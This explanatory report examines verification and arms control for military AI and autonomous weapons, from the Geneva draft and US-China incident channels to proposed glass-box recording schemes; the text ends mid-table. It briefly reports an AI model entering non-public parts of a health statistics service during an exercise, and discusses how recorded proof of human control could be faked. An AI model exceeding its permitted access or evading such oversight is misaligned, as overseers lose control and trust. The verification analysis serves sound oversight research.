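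China was among the states that said they supported or were open to a new protocol, according to Bot Mutiny. But a protocol on Chinese terms might cover few weapons. In a position paper for the 2018 talks, China listed five basic characteristics of the weapons it had in mind, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that it can learn and expand its own functions beyond what people expect. A drone that its operator can recall would not meet this description, and few armies would want a drone they could not recall.

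The position of Britain, France and Germany is unclear. Bot Mutiny lists them among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, along with South Korea, Japan and Turkey, but also describes European and NATO states in general as willing to have a protocol.

Supporters of a treaty reply that governments wrote the laws of war without automated targeting decisions in mind. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role in developing those laws, proposed new rules in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. An army may lawfully attack a civilian bus while it is carrying troops, but the bus is much more likely than a tank to be back in civilian use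 by the time an autonomous weapon strikes it.

### Compliance in the draft text

The draft dated 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (2025) by the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), contains almost nothing on verification. The draft covers any combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. Under the draft, states may not use such a system against civilians, or if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects as international humanitarian law requires. They also need "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which they should ensure through measures such as limiting the types of target and the area and duration of an operation.

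Three provisions come closest to a system for checking compliance:

- States should review new weapons for legality. The draft encourages a voluntary exchange of practices on these reviews, subject to national security and commercial secrecy.
- States must take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations by people under their jurisdiction.
- States must have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that may involve violations, and for acting on them.

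Unlike the stronger nuclear treaties, the draft does not provide for declarations or inspections, and it leaves the state under suspicion to judge its own conduct. If an army's autonomous drone destroyed a crowded bus, that army's government would have to investigate, but it would not have to show its findings to anyone abroad.

The provision on stocks has the same gap. States should not make or acquire autonomous weapons that they cannot use lawfully, but may keep the minimum number necessary for training and for developing countermeasures. They do not have to disclose that number. The landmine treaty has a similar exception but requires governments to report the mines they keep.

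By July 2026 the draft also required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the ICRC. Traceability might help an investigator, because it implies that the system leaves a record of what it did. But the record is of little use to other states unless its owner shares it. The two clauses the ICRC proposed adding concern targets, and neither would create a right of inspection.

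In an article summarised in the Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026), León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a researcher at the institute in The Hague, argues that current proposals do not settle who is responsible for an attack when no human is in control. Even perfect evidence of what a drone did might therefore not lead to anyone being held responsible.

### Bans that held and bans that failed

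The absence of inspectors need not make a treaty worthless. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, looked at attempts to control weapons since the Middle Ages and concluded that success depends on whether control is desirable and whether it is feasible. For desirability, governments weigh a weapon's military value against its "horribleness", which includes cruelty, indiscriminate effects and the danger of upsetting the political or military order. Feasibility depends on four conditions:

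- The rule is clear about what it forbids.
- States are able to comply, which includes being able to control their own forces.
- States can verify that others are complying.
- Only a small number of countries have to agree.

Lamberth and Scharre consider verification essential to an agreement's long-term success, but note that it does not always require formal inspections. However, verification was not the problem in some of the best-known failures of arms control.

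Before the First World War, maritime law required a submarine to surface, give warning and take the crew on board before sinking a merchant ship. Germany tried to follow this rule at first, but it did not survive because a submarine on the surface was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship. In the Second World War, Germany and Britain both began by bombing only military targets. In August 1940, German bombers strayed off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler ordered the Blitz. The bombing of London was obvious without inspectors, but the restraint still failed because it was too easy to break by accident.

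By contrast, the CCW's parties banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had come to rely on them. The ban covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, and sets no limit on power or any other property that an inspector could measure. A designer's purpose is about as hard to verify as the purpose of malware, yet the ban has held. Lamberth and Scharre's general explanation is that arms control mostly succeeds for weapons that are not especially valuable. They point out that governments have outlawed chemical weapons almost everywhere but not nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible, because nuclear weapons are uniquely useful to the states that own them.

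They also think fear of retaliation matters more than a rule's legal status. They cite a study by the political scientist James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that reciprocity was the key to compliance with the laws of war. Violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Verification therefore has a role even without inspectors, because a government can only respond to a violation it knows about. Violations were easy to detect in 1940, but with autonomous weapons, an army might wrongly conclude that the enemy had let its drones choose their own targets, and do the same.

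The Geneva draft does not do well on these criteria. Total bans have a better wartime record than rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances, because any use is clearly a violation. The draft permits autonomous weapons if their owners use them lawfully and with a degree of human control that depends on the context, so it resembles the old rules on bombers more than the ban on blinding lasers. A commander might also break it unintentionally if a weapon behaved differently in the field than in tests. Many countries would have to take part, because many can build armed drones.

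### Mines and cluster munitions

Campaigners for a treaty more often cite the bans on anti-personnel landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), which scatter small bombs over a wide area. In both cases, governments frustrated with the CCW negotiated elsewhere, without the major military powers. Løvold thinks supporters of rules on autonomous weapons will now have to do the same. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munition treaty, told the Guardian that a treaty can take as little as 15 months to negotiate.

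Neither treaty relies on routine inspections. Governments report each year on their stocks and on how many weapons they have destroyed, and non-governmental groups check these reports against their own findings. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, which campaigners started in the late 1990s, regularly publishes findings on the record of each country, including those that never joined. Its researchers can do this partly because the weapons leave evidence. Deminers dig up mines and unexploded bomblets, hospitals treat the victims, and specialists can often identify the model and the country that made it.

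The Convention on Cluster Munitions had 112 parties in July 2026, according to its draft *CCM Political Declaration, at the occasion of the Third Review Conference* (2026). The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. Russia has used both kinds of weapon in Ukraine, and the United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023.

Members have also begun to leave the treaties banning cluster munitions and landmines. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to withdraw from the cluster munition convention. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Ukraine's withdrawal could not have taken effect while it was at war. It announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty does not provide for suspension.

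All five countries that left the landmine treaty border Russia, and they gave the Russian threat as their reason. Giving up mines had seemed a small sacrifice in 1997, but once a land war in Europe looked possible, these countries judged mines more useful against an invasion by Russia, which had never accepted the ban. They did not accuse other members of hiding mines, so stricter verification among the members would not have kept them in. The withdrawals therefore support Lamberth and Scharre's point about military value and weaken the case for using the landmine treaty as a model.

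### Whether autonomous weapons are too valuable to ban

Sceptics can argue that autonomous weapons will matter much more in war than blinding lasers or mines. One reason is that a drone that finds its own target can carry on when the enemy jams radio signals, while one that depends on an operator's signal may be lost. The Asser Institute describes a 2024 attack near Bakhmut in which a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants, probably the first time such weapons had killed anyone. It also reports that a Russian drone steered by an Nvidia chip killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Israel joined the United States and Russia, all big arms producers, in opposing binding rules, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International.

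Delay also favours the sceptics. Lamberth and Scharre think it may be easier to ban a weapon before armies build their defences around it, as happened with blinding lasers. In November 2026 activists still described autonomous drone use as limited to select instances, according to ABC News. But the expert group has until 2028 to produce a text, and ratification would take longer. By then some of the 98 states may depend on these weapons themselves.

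Supporters answer that a treaty among willing states can still discourage other states from using a weapon. Members stop buying it, which shrinks the market, and their banks and suppliers become wary of firms that make it. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, citing weak demand and the political climate, although the United States had not joined the convention banning them. Lamberth and Scharre also argue that partly successful agreements can reduce harm to civilians. The withdrawals from the landmine treaty do not refute this, since Norway also borders Russia and its government decided in 2025 to stay in.

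The American deliveries to Ukraine show that stigma has limits. It would probably be weaker still against autonomous weapons, because it depends on someone being able to show what happened. A mine in a field proves that somebody laid it, but the wreck of a drone next to a burnt-out truck proves only that a drone attacked the truck, not whether a person or a program was in control. Even the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people has this problem.

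A treaty could avoid the question by banning something visible. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of a ban on all armed small drones, however they are controlled, rather than only autonomous ones. Researchers could monitor such a ban much as they monitor the bans on mines and cluster munitions. But governments would have to give up a far larger class of weapons, including the remotely piloted drones that both armies in Ukraine now rely on.

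## Declarations and incident channels between governments

Outside Geneva, governments have agreed on several texts about military AI since 2023. All are voluntary, and none gives states a way to check whether others comply. The most detailed is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023 and revised with other governments that November. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including Japan, South Korea and most NATO members, but not China or Russia.

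### The Political Declaration

The revised declaration has ten measures. Under them, armed forces should, among other things:

- review the legality of their AI capabilities;
- have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, such as weapons;
- train operators to understand a system's limits, so that they don't trust it too much;
- define what each system is for, and test it rigorously for those uses throughout its life;
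- be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

Suppose an army tests a targeting program on footage of desert roads and then uses it in a city. That would go against the declaration's measure on testing. The army's testers, and perhaps the contractor, would know, but a foreign government would see only the strikes. Even with the test records, it might struggle to prove a violation, because the declaration sets no error rate or minimum number of tests. Outsiders can fairly easily check whether a state has published a policy on military AI, but not whether its armed forces follow it.

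The declaration's standing under President Trump, who took office in January 2025, is unclear. A political declaration has no withdrawal procedure, so a government can stop following it without telling anyone.

### The REAIM summits

The United States launched the declaration at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands hosted in The Hague. About sixty governments there, including those of the United States and China, supported a "call to action" so general that it would be hard to violate. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, 61 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more specific "blueprint for action", under which humans remain responsible for the use of military AI. At the third, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a list of twenty principles, and neither the United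 States nor China did so.

Support fell as the texts became more specific, although tension between Washington and its European allies may also have kept some governments away in 2026. The A Coruña text encourages states to share information about how they oversee military AI, where national security allows. A government that shares nothing can cite this exception, and other states could not tell whether it was justified.

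### Human control over nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They did not sign a joint document. Each government published its own account of the meeting.

The statement covers less than it might seem to. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had promised human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. A president might have only minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles, and an AI system could analyse the radar data and recommend a launch, leaving a human to make the decision but doing most of the analysis behind it. The Lima wording permits this, but the 2022 wording arguably does not, because it also covers informing the decision.

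A violation of the Lima commitment would be a machine with authority to order a launch, hidden in the most secret part of a state's armed forces. There is little historical reason to think outsiders would notice it. In 1985 the Soviet Union put into service a system called Perimeter, which could pass on launch orders if an attack had cut off the country's leaders. The public learned of it only in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when the American analyst Bruce Blair described it. Perimeter appears to have kept a small crew in the chain of command, so it might not have broken the commitment, but a foreign government would have had to know how the system worked to judge that.

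States have still had reason to make the promise. Few leaders want to hand over this decision, so neither government gives up much by promising not to, and each gains a little reassurance about the other.

### The dialogue and channel of September 2026

The United States and China discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024 and took it up again in 2026, this time mainly through their trade negotiators. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York, where American officials proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Within a week, after a summit in Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's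 risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements. They are almost identical, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence" and promised the next exchange "by" November 2026, while China's State Council promised it "in" November. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was not clear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what a notification would contain.

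In a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent described some of the American side's expectations, saying the two governments would exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. China's public summary did not list these topics, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week after the speech, neither government had publicly named anyone to staff the channel or explained what should happen after an alert.

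Chinese commentators noticed the same gaps. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, said the next talks should settle which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share, and what should happen if a government fails to report one. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) said the first question involves a dispute over who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security. Each government wants a say, and China does not want the United States to set the threshold alone.

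Huxiu also retold a CNN report about the kind of accident such a channel might cover. During the conflict between the United States and Iran, an American special operations analyst reportedly used a chatbot to examine a Chinese cargo ship. It wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for the boarding when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. CNN cited four sources, and the Pentagon declined to comment. Neither government has linked the incident to the new channel.

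If the report is right, the cargo ship case shows how much the definition of a "serious incident" would matter. Bessent described the channel as a way to give notice of a serious incident involving a country's own models. The case might qualify, but the operation never took place, and reporting it would have meant telling Beijing that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship by mistake. A government in that position has an obvious reason to decide that the incident was not serious.

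The two governments have not published any duty to report particular events, so for now a failure to report one cannot be a violation. If they set a clear threshold, a government would violate it by knowing about an incident that met the threshold and not reporting it. The other government might learn of the incident from a victim, a journalist or its own spies. Often a company would know before either government. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. A government can use the channel to warn the other about such an incident only after the company has told it.

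### What happened in November

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The meeting lasted about an hour (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump told NBC afterwards that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, 2026, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*).

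Bessent described a more definite result the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) relays the vaguer Chinese account, in which Xi called for cooperation against AI's security risks and for AI always to remain under human control. That account does not mention military operations.

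Even under Bessent's version, an army could have a general approve an offensive and then let software choose every target, since a human would have been involved in launching it. A foreign observer would also need to know which operations count as major.

Neither Bessent's remarks nor the Chinese account of the summit mentions a dialogue session. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session as scheduled for that month. Officials may have met in Shenzhen without announcing it, and the two governments could count the presidents' conversation as the exchange. But the public outcome was a general agreement about human control, and there was no sign that the incident channel had opened. The presidents were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

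### A channel is not a limit

Lonergan argues that the arrangement should be judged as a set of confidence-building measures, not as arms control. It would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them, and it has no mechanism for verification or enforcement. It could still be worth having because both countries, while competing for AI's military advantages, worry that AI could cause a war by accident. Lonergan cites a 2021 Chinese position paper that lists strategic miscalculation among the risks of military AI.

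Confidence-building measures (CBMs) give a government more information when it has to interpret a rival's behaviour. A hypothetical case shows what an incident channel could add and where it could fail. Suppose that American AI models break into Chinese power companies' networks 100 times, and that 20 of the break-ins are deliberate attacks and 80 are accidents. With no other information, China should estimate a 20 percent chance that any given break-in is an attack.

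Now suppose that the United States reports 60 of the 80 accidents through the channel but learns of the other 20 too late. It also falsely reports 5 of the 20 attacks as accidents. China receives 65 messages, of which 5 are false, so an intrusion that comes with a message has about an 8 percent chance of being an attack. Of the 35 intrusions without a message, 15 are attacks, or 43 percent. The channel reassures China about the intrusions that come with a message, but it makes the others look more suspicious, even though 20 of them are accidents that the United States did not know about in time.

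If the United States lied about every attack, China would receive 80 messages, 20 of them false. The chance of an attack after a message would then be 25 percent, slightly higher than with no channel. The channel's usefulness therefore depends on how often the sender lies and how quickly it learns of its own accidents. Verification could help reduce lying, since a government is less likely to lie if the other side can check its explanation against other evidence.

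Christopher LaRoche, whom EconoTimes quotes from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, said the two countries do not agree on which incidents deserve a warning or how to respond to one, so either might still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

### Incidents at sea

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 is the best precedent for rules about dangerous accidents. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often followed each other closely, and each side's aircraft flew low over the other's ships. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed after flying past an American aircraft carrier in the Norwegian Sea. Washington proposed talks in 1968, and the two navies signed the agreement in Moscow four years later.

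It did not limit the size of either navy or where its ships could sail on the high seas. It mostly regulated how they behaved near each other:

- Ships had to follow the international rules for avoiding collisions, and a ship watching another had to keep far enough away to avoid one.
- Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships.
- They could not shine searchlights at the other ship's bridge.
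- They had to use agreed signals when manoeuvring close together.
- Each navy would normally give three to five days' notice of anything it did at sea that endangered ships or aircraft.

Naval attachés exchanged information about incidents, and the navies met every year to review complaints. In 1983 the American Secretary of the Navy, John Lehman, said there were far fewer incidents than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Better political relations in the 1970s may explain part of the decline, but relations had deteriorated badly again by the time Lehman spoke.

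The agreement also had limits. In February 1988, two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea, off Crimea. The Soviets said the Americans were in Soviet territorial waters without permission, while the Americans claimed a right of passage under international law. The navies could not settle that dispute through the agreement's rules for ships on the high seas.

Unlike most confidence-building measures, the Incidents at Sea Agreement was a formal agreement with definite obligations. It had no inspectors because the crews could observe violations themselves. If a Soviet crew aimed a gun at an American destroyer, the American crew could see and photograph it. Both navies also had sailors at risk, so each wanted the other to keep the rules.

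An AI incident usually has no outside witness who can tell what caused it. A foreign navy can see an uncrewed ship turn towards it, but cannot tell whether an officer ordered the turn or the software misread a radar signal.

### Horowitz and Scharre's proposals

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested adapting the 1972 agreement. (Horowitz later worked on the Political Declaration at the Pentagon.) Their version would set rules for how autonomous ships, aircraft and other vehicles behave around another country's forces. The rules could be quite simple. For example, an uncrewed ship might have to keep a certain distance from a crewed one, and the crewed ship's captain could see whether it did.

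They also proposed CBMs that would work in other ways:

- Governments could promote shared norms, and officers and researchers from rival countries could meet to discuss AI's risks.
- Armed forces could explain how they test AI systems, without handing over the results.
- They could mark vehicles to show that they are autonomous, or keep them out of agreed areas.
- Nuclear powers could commit to human control over launch decisions, and agree not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles.

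These measures differ in how easily a rival could notice a violation. A rival can identify an autonomous ship in a forbidden area if it is marked correctly, but an unmarked one might look just like a remotely piloted ship. Nobody outside an army can tell whether its description of its tests is true. The proposed ban on putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles would go beyond a confidence-building measure, because it would limit a type of weapon. It would also be the easiest of the nuclear proposals to check, at least in part, because such vehicles are physical objects that need factories, tests and bases. Russia would have to give up Poseidon, its uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo, so it would probably refuse.

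Talks between experts are probably the easiest proposal to carry out. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing should start talking regularly before an emergency forces them to. EconoTimes reports a similar suggestion from Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution. Chan would begin with non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could delay even this.

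### Whether confidence-building leads to limits

The strongest evidence that confidence-building measures can lead to binding limits comes from Europe. In 1975 the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and most European countries agreed in Helsinki to give each other voluntary notice at least 21 days before military manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops. At a conference in Stockholm in 1986 they lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops and extended the notice to 42 days. They also required each state to admit the others' inspectors within 36 hours of a request, up to three times a year.

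American inspectors used this right in August 1987 to observe a Soviet exercise near Minsk. That December, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, which allowed much more intrusive inspections, and the treaty capping conventional forces in Europe followed in 1990. The Soviet Union therefore let foreign inspectors observe its exercises before it let them monitor missile plants or count tanks.

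However, the voluntary notifications had been running for more than a decade by then without producing any limits. Separate talks on reducing troops in central Europe had been stuck since 1973. Both changed course after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and decided that the Soviet Union could accept inspections. The confidence-building measures probably made this easier by giving officers experience of working with the other side, but they did not cause the decision.

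Other CBMs have lasted for decades without leading to limits. After the Incidents at Sea Agreement, the Soviets wanted to negotiate limits on navies, but the United States had the stronger fleet and refused. India and Pakistan have an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear sites, and they have exchanged lists of those sites every January since 1992. The exchanges have continued through several crises, but neither country has accepted a cap on its nuclear weapons.

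Biological weapons offer the best case for the opposite fear, that CBMs replace verification, but even there CBMs probably did not prevent inspections. The 1972 treaty banning these weapons has no inspections. In 1986 its members agreed to a CBM, a yearly exchange of information on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. Negotiators later spent years drafting a binding system of inspections, which the United States rejected in 2001. The yearly exchange continued, but many members don't submit reports. American officials rejected inspections on the grounds that they would fail to catch violators and would expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories, not because they already had the reports. Both arguments would probably have had the same force without any CBMs.

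The historical record does not show that confidence-building measures generally lead to hard arms control or displace it. They have helped when governments had other reasons to accept limits. Without those reasons, they have stayed as they were or fallen out of use.

### The case for relying on them

Supporters can fairly say that confidence-building measures (CBMs) are the most that rival powers will accept on AI for now. CBMs can be agreed quickly. In September 2026, the United States and China went from a proposal to an announced agreement in six days, while the Geneva talks have been going on since 2014. CBMs also cost little, and they let a government warn of an accident without showing foreigners its model weights or military data. They do not require either side to slow down. The United States tightened China's access to advanced AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and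 the presidents still discussed human control there.

But announcing a channel is much quicker than getting it working. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their first hotline in June 1963 and had it running by the end of August. By contrast, two months after the Washington summit, the United States and China had not said who would answer an AI alert. The United States waited more than two years for the Soviet Union to accept talks on incidents at sea, and the negotiations then ran from October 1971 to May 1972. The resulting agreement was useful mainly because its rules were definite. A similarly precise agreement on AI might also take years, and would then save much less time than it seems to.

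Another problem is that China has tended to withhold contact when relations are bad, which is when an AI channel would matter most. After an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in April 2001, American officials spent hours trying to reach anyone in authority. In August 2022 China suspended several military dialogues in protest at a visit to Taiwan by the Speaker of the US House of Representatives. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. According to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, the September summit also produced a plan for a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries. A signed memorandum might make a refusal more awkward, but it would not oblige a minister to answer a call.

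Reinhold, who looked for parts of military AI that states could verifiably limit, considers confidence-building measures (CBMs) helpful but not enough. The evidence favours his view, mainly because CBMs deal with accidents and misunderstandings. If a government deliberately lets software choose targets, or builds ever larger systems for its armed forces, a rival would gain little by asking about it. CBMs are also weak because they demand little of governments. A government can easily make a promise that reveals almost nothing, so other states learn little from it about whether the government means to keep it.

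This is a reason to make the measures more specific, and the Stockholm agreement suggests how. Its members began with notification of events that were large, brief and tied to a place, and only later added the right to inspect them. An AI incident lacks these properties, because it may be over before anyone knows about it and leave most of the evidence on one company's computers. Notification of large training runs would be closer to the European model, since training takes weeks and needs a building full of chips.

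## Checking that a human ordered an attack

None of the texts that governments have adopted or drafted on military AI gives one state a way to check how another uses autonomous weapons. Researchers have proposed several methods, but all face the same objection. A drone that attacks on an operator's command and a drone that picks its own targets can have the same camera, computer and missiles, and differ only in their software. The physicists Gubrud and Altmann (2013) warned in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that converting one into the other might take no more than a software switch.

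An inspector could in principle read the software, but Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, thinks armed forces would consider this much too intrusive. Even if they allowed it and the inspector found nothing wrong, they could load a different version soon afterwards. By contrast, the number of stages in a missile measured at Votkinsk would not change overnight.

The US Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018. A chapter of its 2021 final report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, calls arms control for such weapons "currently technically unverifiable". The commission recommended that the Defense and Energy Departments work on ways to verify future agreements. But it also opposed a global ban for reasons unrelated to inspection, so better verification alone would probably not have changed its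 position. It thought that armies could use well-tested autonomous weapons lawfully if a human authorised their use, and it saw little evidence that America's rivals tested theirs as carefully.

Researchers have proposed three main methods of verification. States could count armed drones by their visible features, inspect selected parts of each drone's hardware and software, or check after an attack that a human ordered it.

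### Counting what shows on the outside

A treaty could limit all armed drones, whether a person or software controls them. Inspectors would then look for bomb bays, guns, or mounting points under the wings, and could ignore the software. Gubrud and Altmann thought a complete ban on uncrewed armed vehicles would be straightforward to check.

The precedent is the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which allowed NATO and the Warsaw Pact 20,000 tanks each between the Atlantic and the Urals. It defined a tank by features inspectors could measure: an empty weight of at least 16.5 tonnes and a gun of at least 75 millimetres that could turn full circle. Because some vehicles looked alike, one that shared a chassis with an armoured personnel carrier escaped the treaty's limits only if it was built or altered so that it could not carry an infantry squad. The parties destroyed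 or converted more than 52,000 pieces of equipment by the end of 1995. The treaty later broke down for political reasons. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023, and NATO's members responded by suspending theirs.

Altmann would prefer a ban of this kind on armed drones but thinks the chance has passed. By his count, about 40 countries had armed drones in 2024, and about 30 were producing or developing their own. He doesn't expect them to give these weapons up any time soon.

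The war in Ukraine has made counting harder still. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, writes that Ukraine and Russia have each built and fielded more than a million drones, more than fifty times the number of tanks that the CFE Treaty allowed a whole alliance. Many are small, and a quadcopter sold for filming has no bomb bay to inspect because it can be armed by taping a grenade to it. A limit based on visible features might still work for large drones that carry missiles under their wings, since those need airfields and hangars, but it would miss most of the drones in this war.

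### Looking inside the drone

Mittelsteadt assumes that no state will let inspectors read all of a drone's software, and tries to work out how little they need to see. A drone's computer system has many subsystems, such as navigation, communications, fuel and weapon release. The owner would keep most of them closed, and inspectors would assume that AI controls those. The owner would open only the subsystems that the treaty reserves for human control, such as weapon release. Mittelsteadt calls these a verification zone.

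Inspectors would then trace where the command to fire can come from. If it can come from the closed part, AI might be giving it. The drone passes if the command can come only from open parts and leads back to a human operator.

The owner could separate the two parts by not wiring them together, or by sending all commands through a checkpoint, a short program simple enough for an inspector to understand. A checkpoint could let a navigation AI pass on a target's coordinates but block any order to fire that the AI sends. Mittelsteadt concedes that engineers would have to redesign many existing systems, that the checkpoint might slow them down, and that opening any part of a weapon's software makes it easier to hack.

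The method suits a drone that launches a missile and flies home, but many drones in Ukraine attack by flying into the target and exploding. A soldier can arm the warhead before take-off, and from then on the software that steers the drone also determines what it hits. The verification zone would then have to include navigation and image recognition, which are probably the parts an army would least like to show.

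Inspectors could instead look for AI chips, without reading any code. If the weapon-release system has no AI chip and no connection to one, AI probably does not control it. Mittelsteadt considers this only an initial check, because a small drone may be able to run AI on an ordinary processor. But Kallenborn would treat a missing AI chip as strong evidence that a drone cannot act autonomously. Mittelsteadt's caution seems safer for small drones.

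Both accept that finding a chip proves much less, and such finds are becoming common. According to Trench Art, a website that covers the war, Ukraine's short-range attack drones began to get AI targeting on a large scale in 2025, and its mid-range drones followed in 2026. The AI steers the drone over the last stretch if jamming cuts off the operator, so the hardware is now useful even on a drone whose target a human has chosen.

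Mittelsteadt also suggests ways to detect whether an army has changed the software after an inspection. Inspectors could keep a hash of the approved code, rather than the code itself, and compare it with a fresh hash on the next visit. This would work well for software that rarely changes. But in a war, programmers update drones all the time, and a harmless navigation fix changes the hash just as a new autonomous attack mode would.

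Another suggestion uses the faint electromagnetic radiation that computers give off as they run. A sensor attached to the drone would record the normal pattern and report any deviation. Researchers funded by the Pentagon tested almost the same method on malware and detected it more than 99 percent of the time. But ageing circuits, power lines and jamming equipment can also alter the readings, and jamming is common at the front in Ukraine.

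### Sealing a record of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann propose that a state show afterwards that a human ordered each attack it made, rather than prove that its drones cannot attack by themselves. Gubrud (2014) argues in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that it may be quite possible to check a duty of human control over each use of force, even though checking a ban on autonomous weapons as such may be impractical.

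Their scheme would need a treaty organisation with its own inspectors. With the details that Altmann added in 2024, it works as follows.

1. The state registers its remotely operated weapons with the organisation. Each weapon and each operator's console gets a "glass box", a recording device whose hardware and software are known to everyone.
2. During an attack, the console records what the operator sees, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The weapon records its own data, such as the launch of a missile. The state keeps both recordings.
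3. The console's glass box stores a hash of its recording and the time of the order to attack. The weapon's glass box stores a hash of the weapon's data and the time at which it fired.
4. Immediately after the attack, the console sends its hash and time over the radio link, and the weapon's glass box stores them too. This shows that the two were in contact.
5. Inspectors collect the hashes and times on periodic visits, or download them from a national server through a secure channel.
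6. Months later, the organisation asks for the original recordings of some attacks. It computes their hashes and compares them with the ones it already holds.

The organisation learns only when an attack happened from the hashes. A thief who stole its whole database would have a list of times and meaningless characters. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, since armed forces already routinely record their remote-controlled attacks.

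Gubrud and Altmann would exempt some defensive weapons. For example, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles may have to fire before anyone can decide whether it should, so they would allow it to fire automatically under human supervision, though never at people.

### An imaginary strike

Suppose that an operator is flying a registered drone on 3 March.

- At 14:02:10 she marks a truck on her screen.
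- At 14:02:31 she orders the drone to fire. The console's glass box stores this time and the hash of the recording. A real hash would be much longer, but call it 7d41.
- At 14:02:32 the drone's glass box registers the launch.
- At 14:02:35 the console's code and time reach the drone by radio, and its glass box stores them.
- On 20 March inspectors collect the codes from both boxes.
- On 10 November the treaty organisation asks for the recording from the console.

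If the recording that arrives in November also gives the code 7d41, it is the one the console sealed in March, because changing a single bit would have produced a different code. The inspectors can watch the operator choose the truck and see from the times that her order came one second before the launch.

A match does not prove that the recorded scene was genuine. Software might have chosen the truck and fired while a soldier moved the controls for the camera. But the state could not alter the recording afterwards, so it would have had to stage the scene during the attack, which would be much harder than forging a recording with eight months to do it.

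If something fails to match, the meaning depends on what it is:

| Finding | What it suggests | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The recording does not give 7d41 | Someone edited or replaced it | A damaged disk, or the wrong file |
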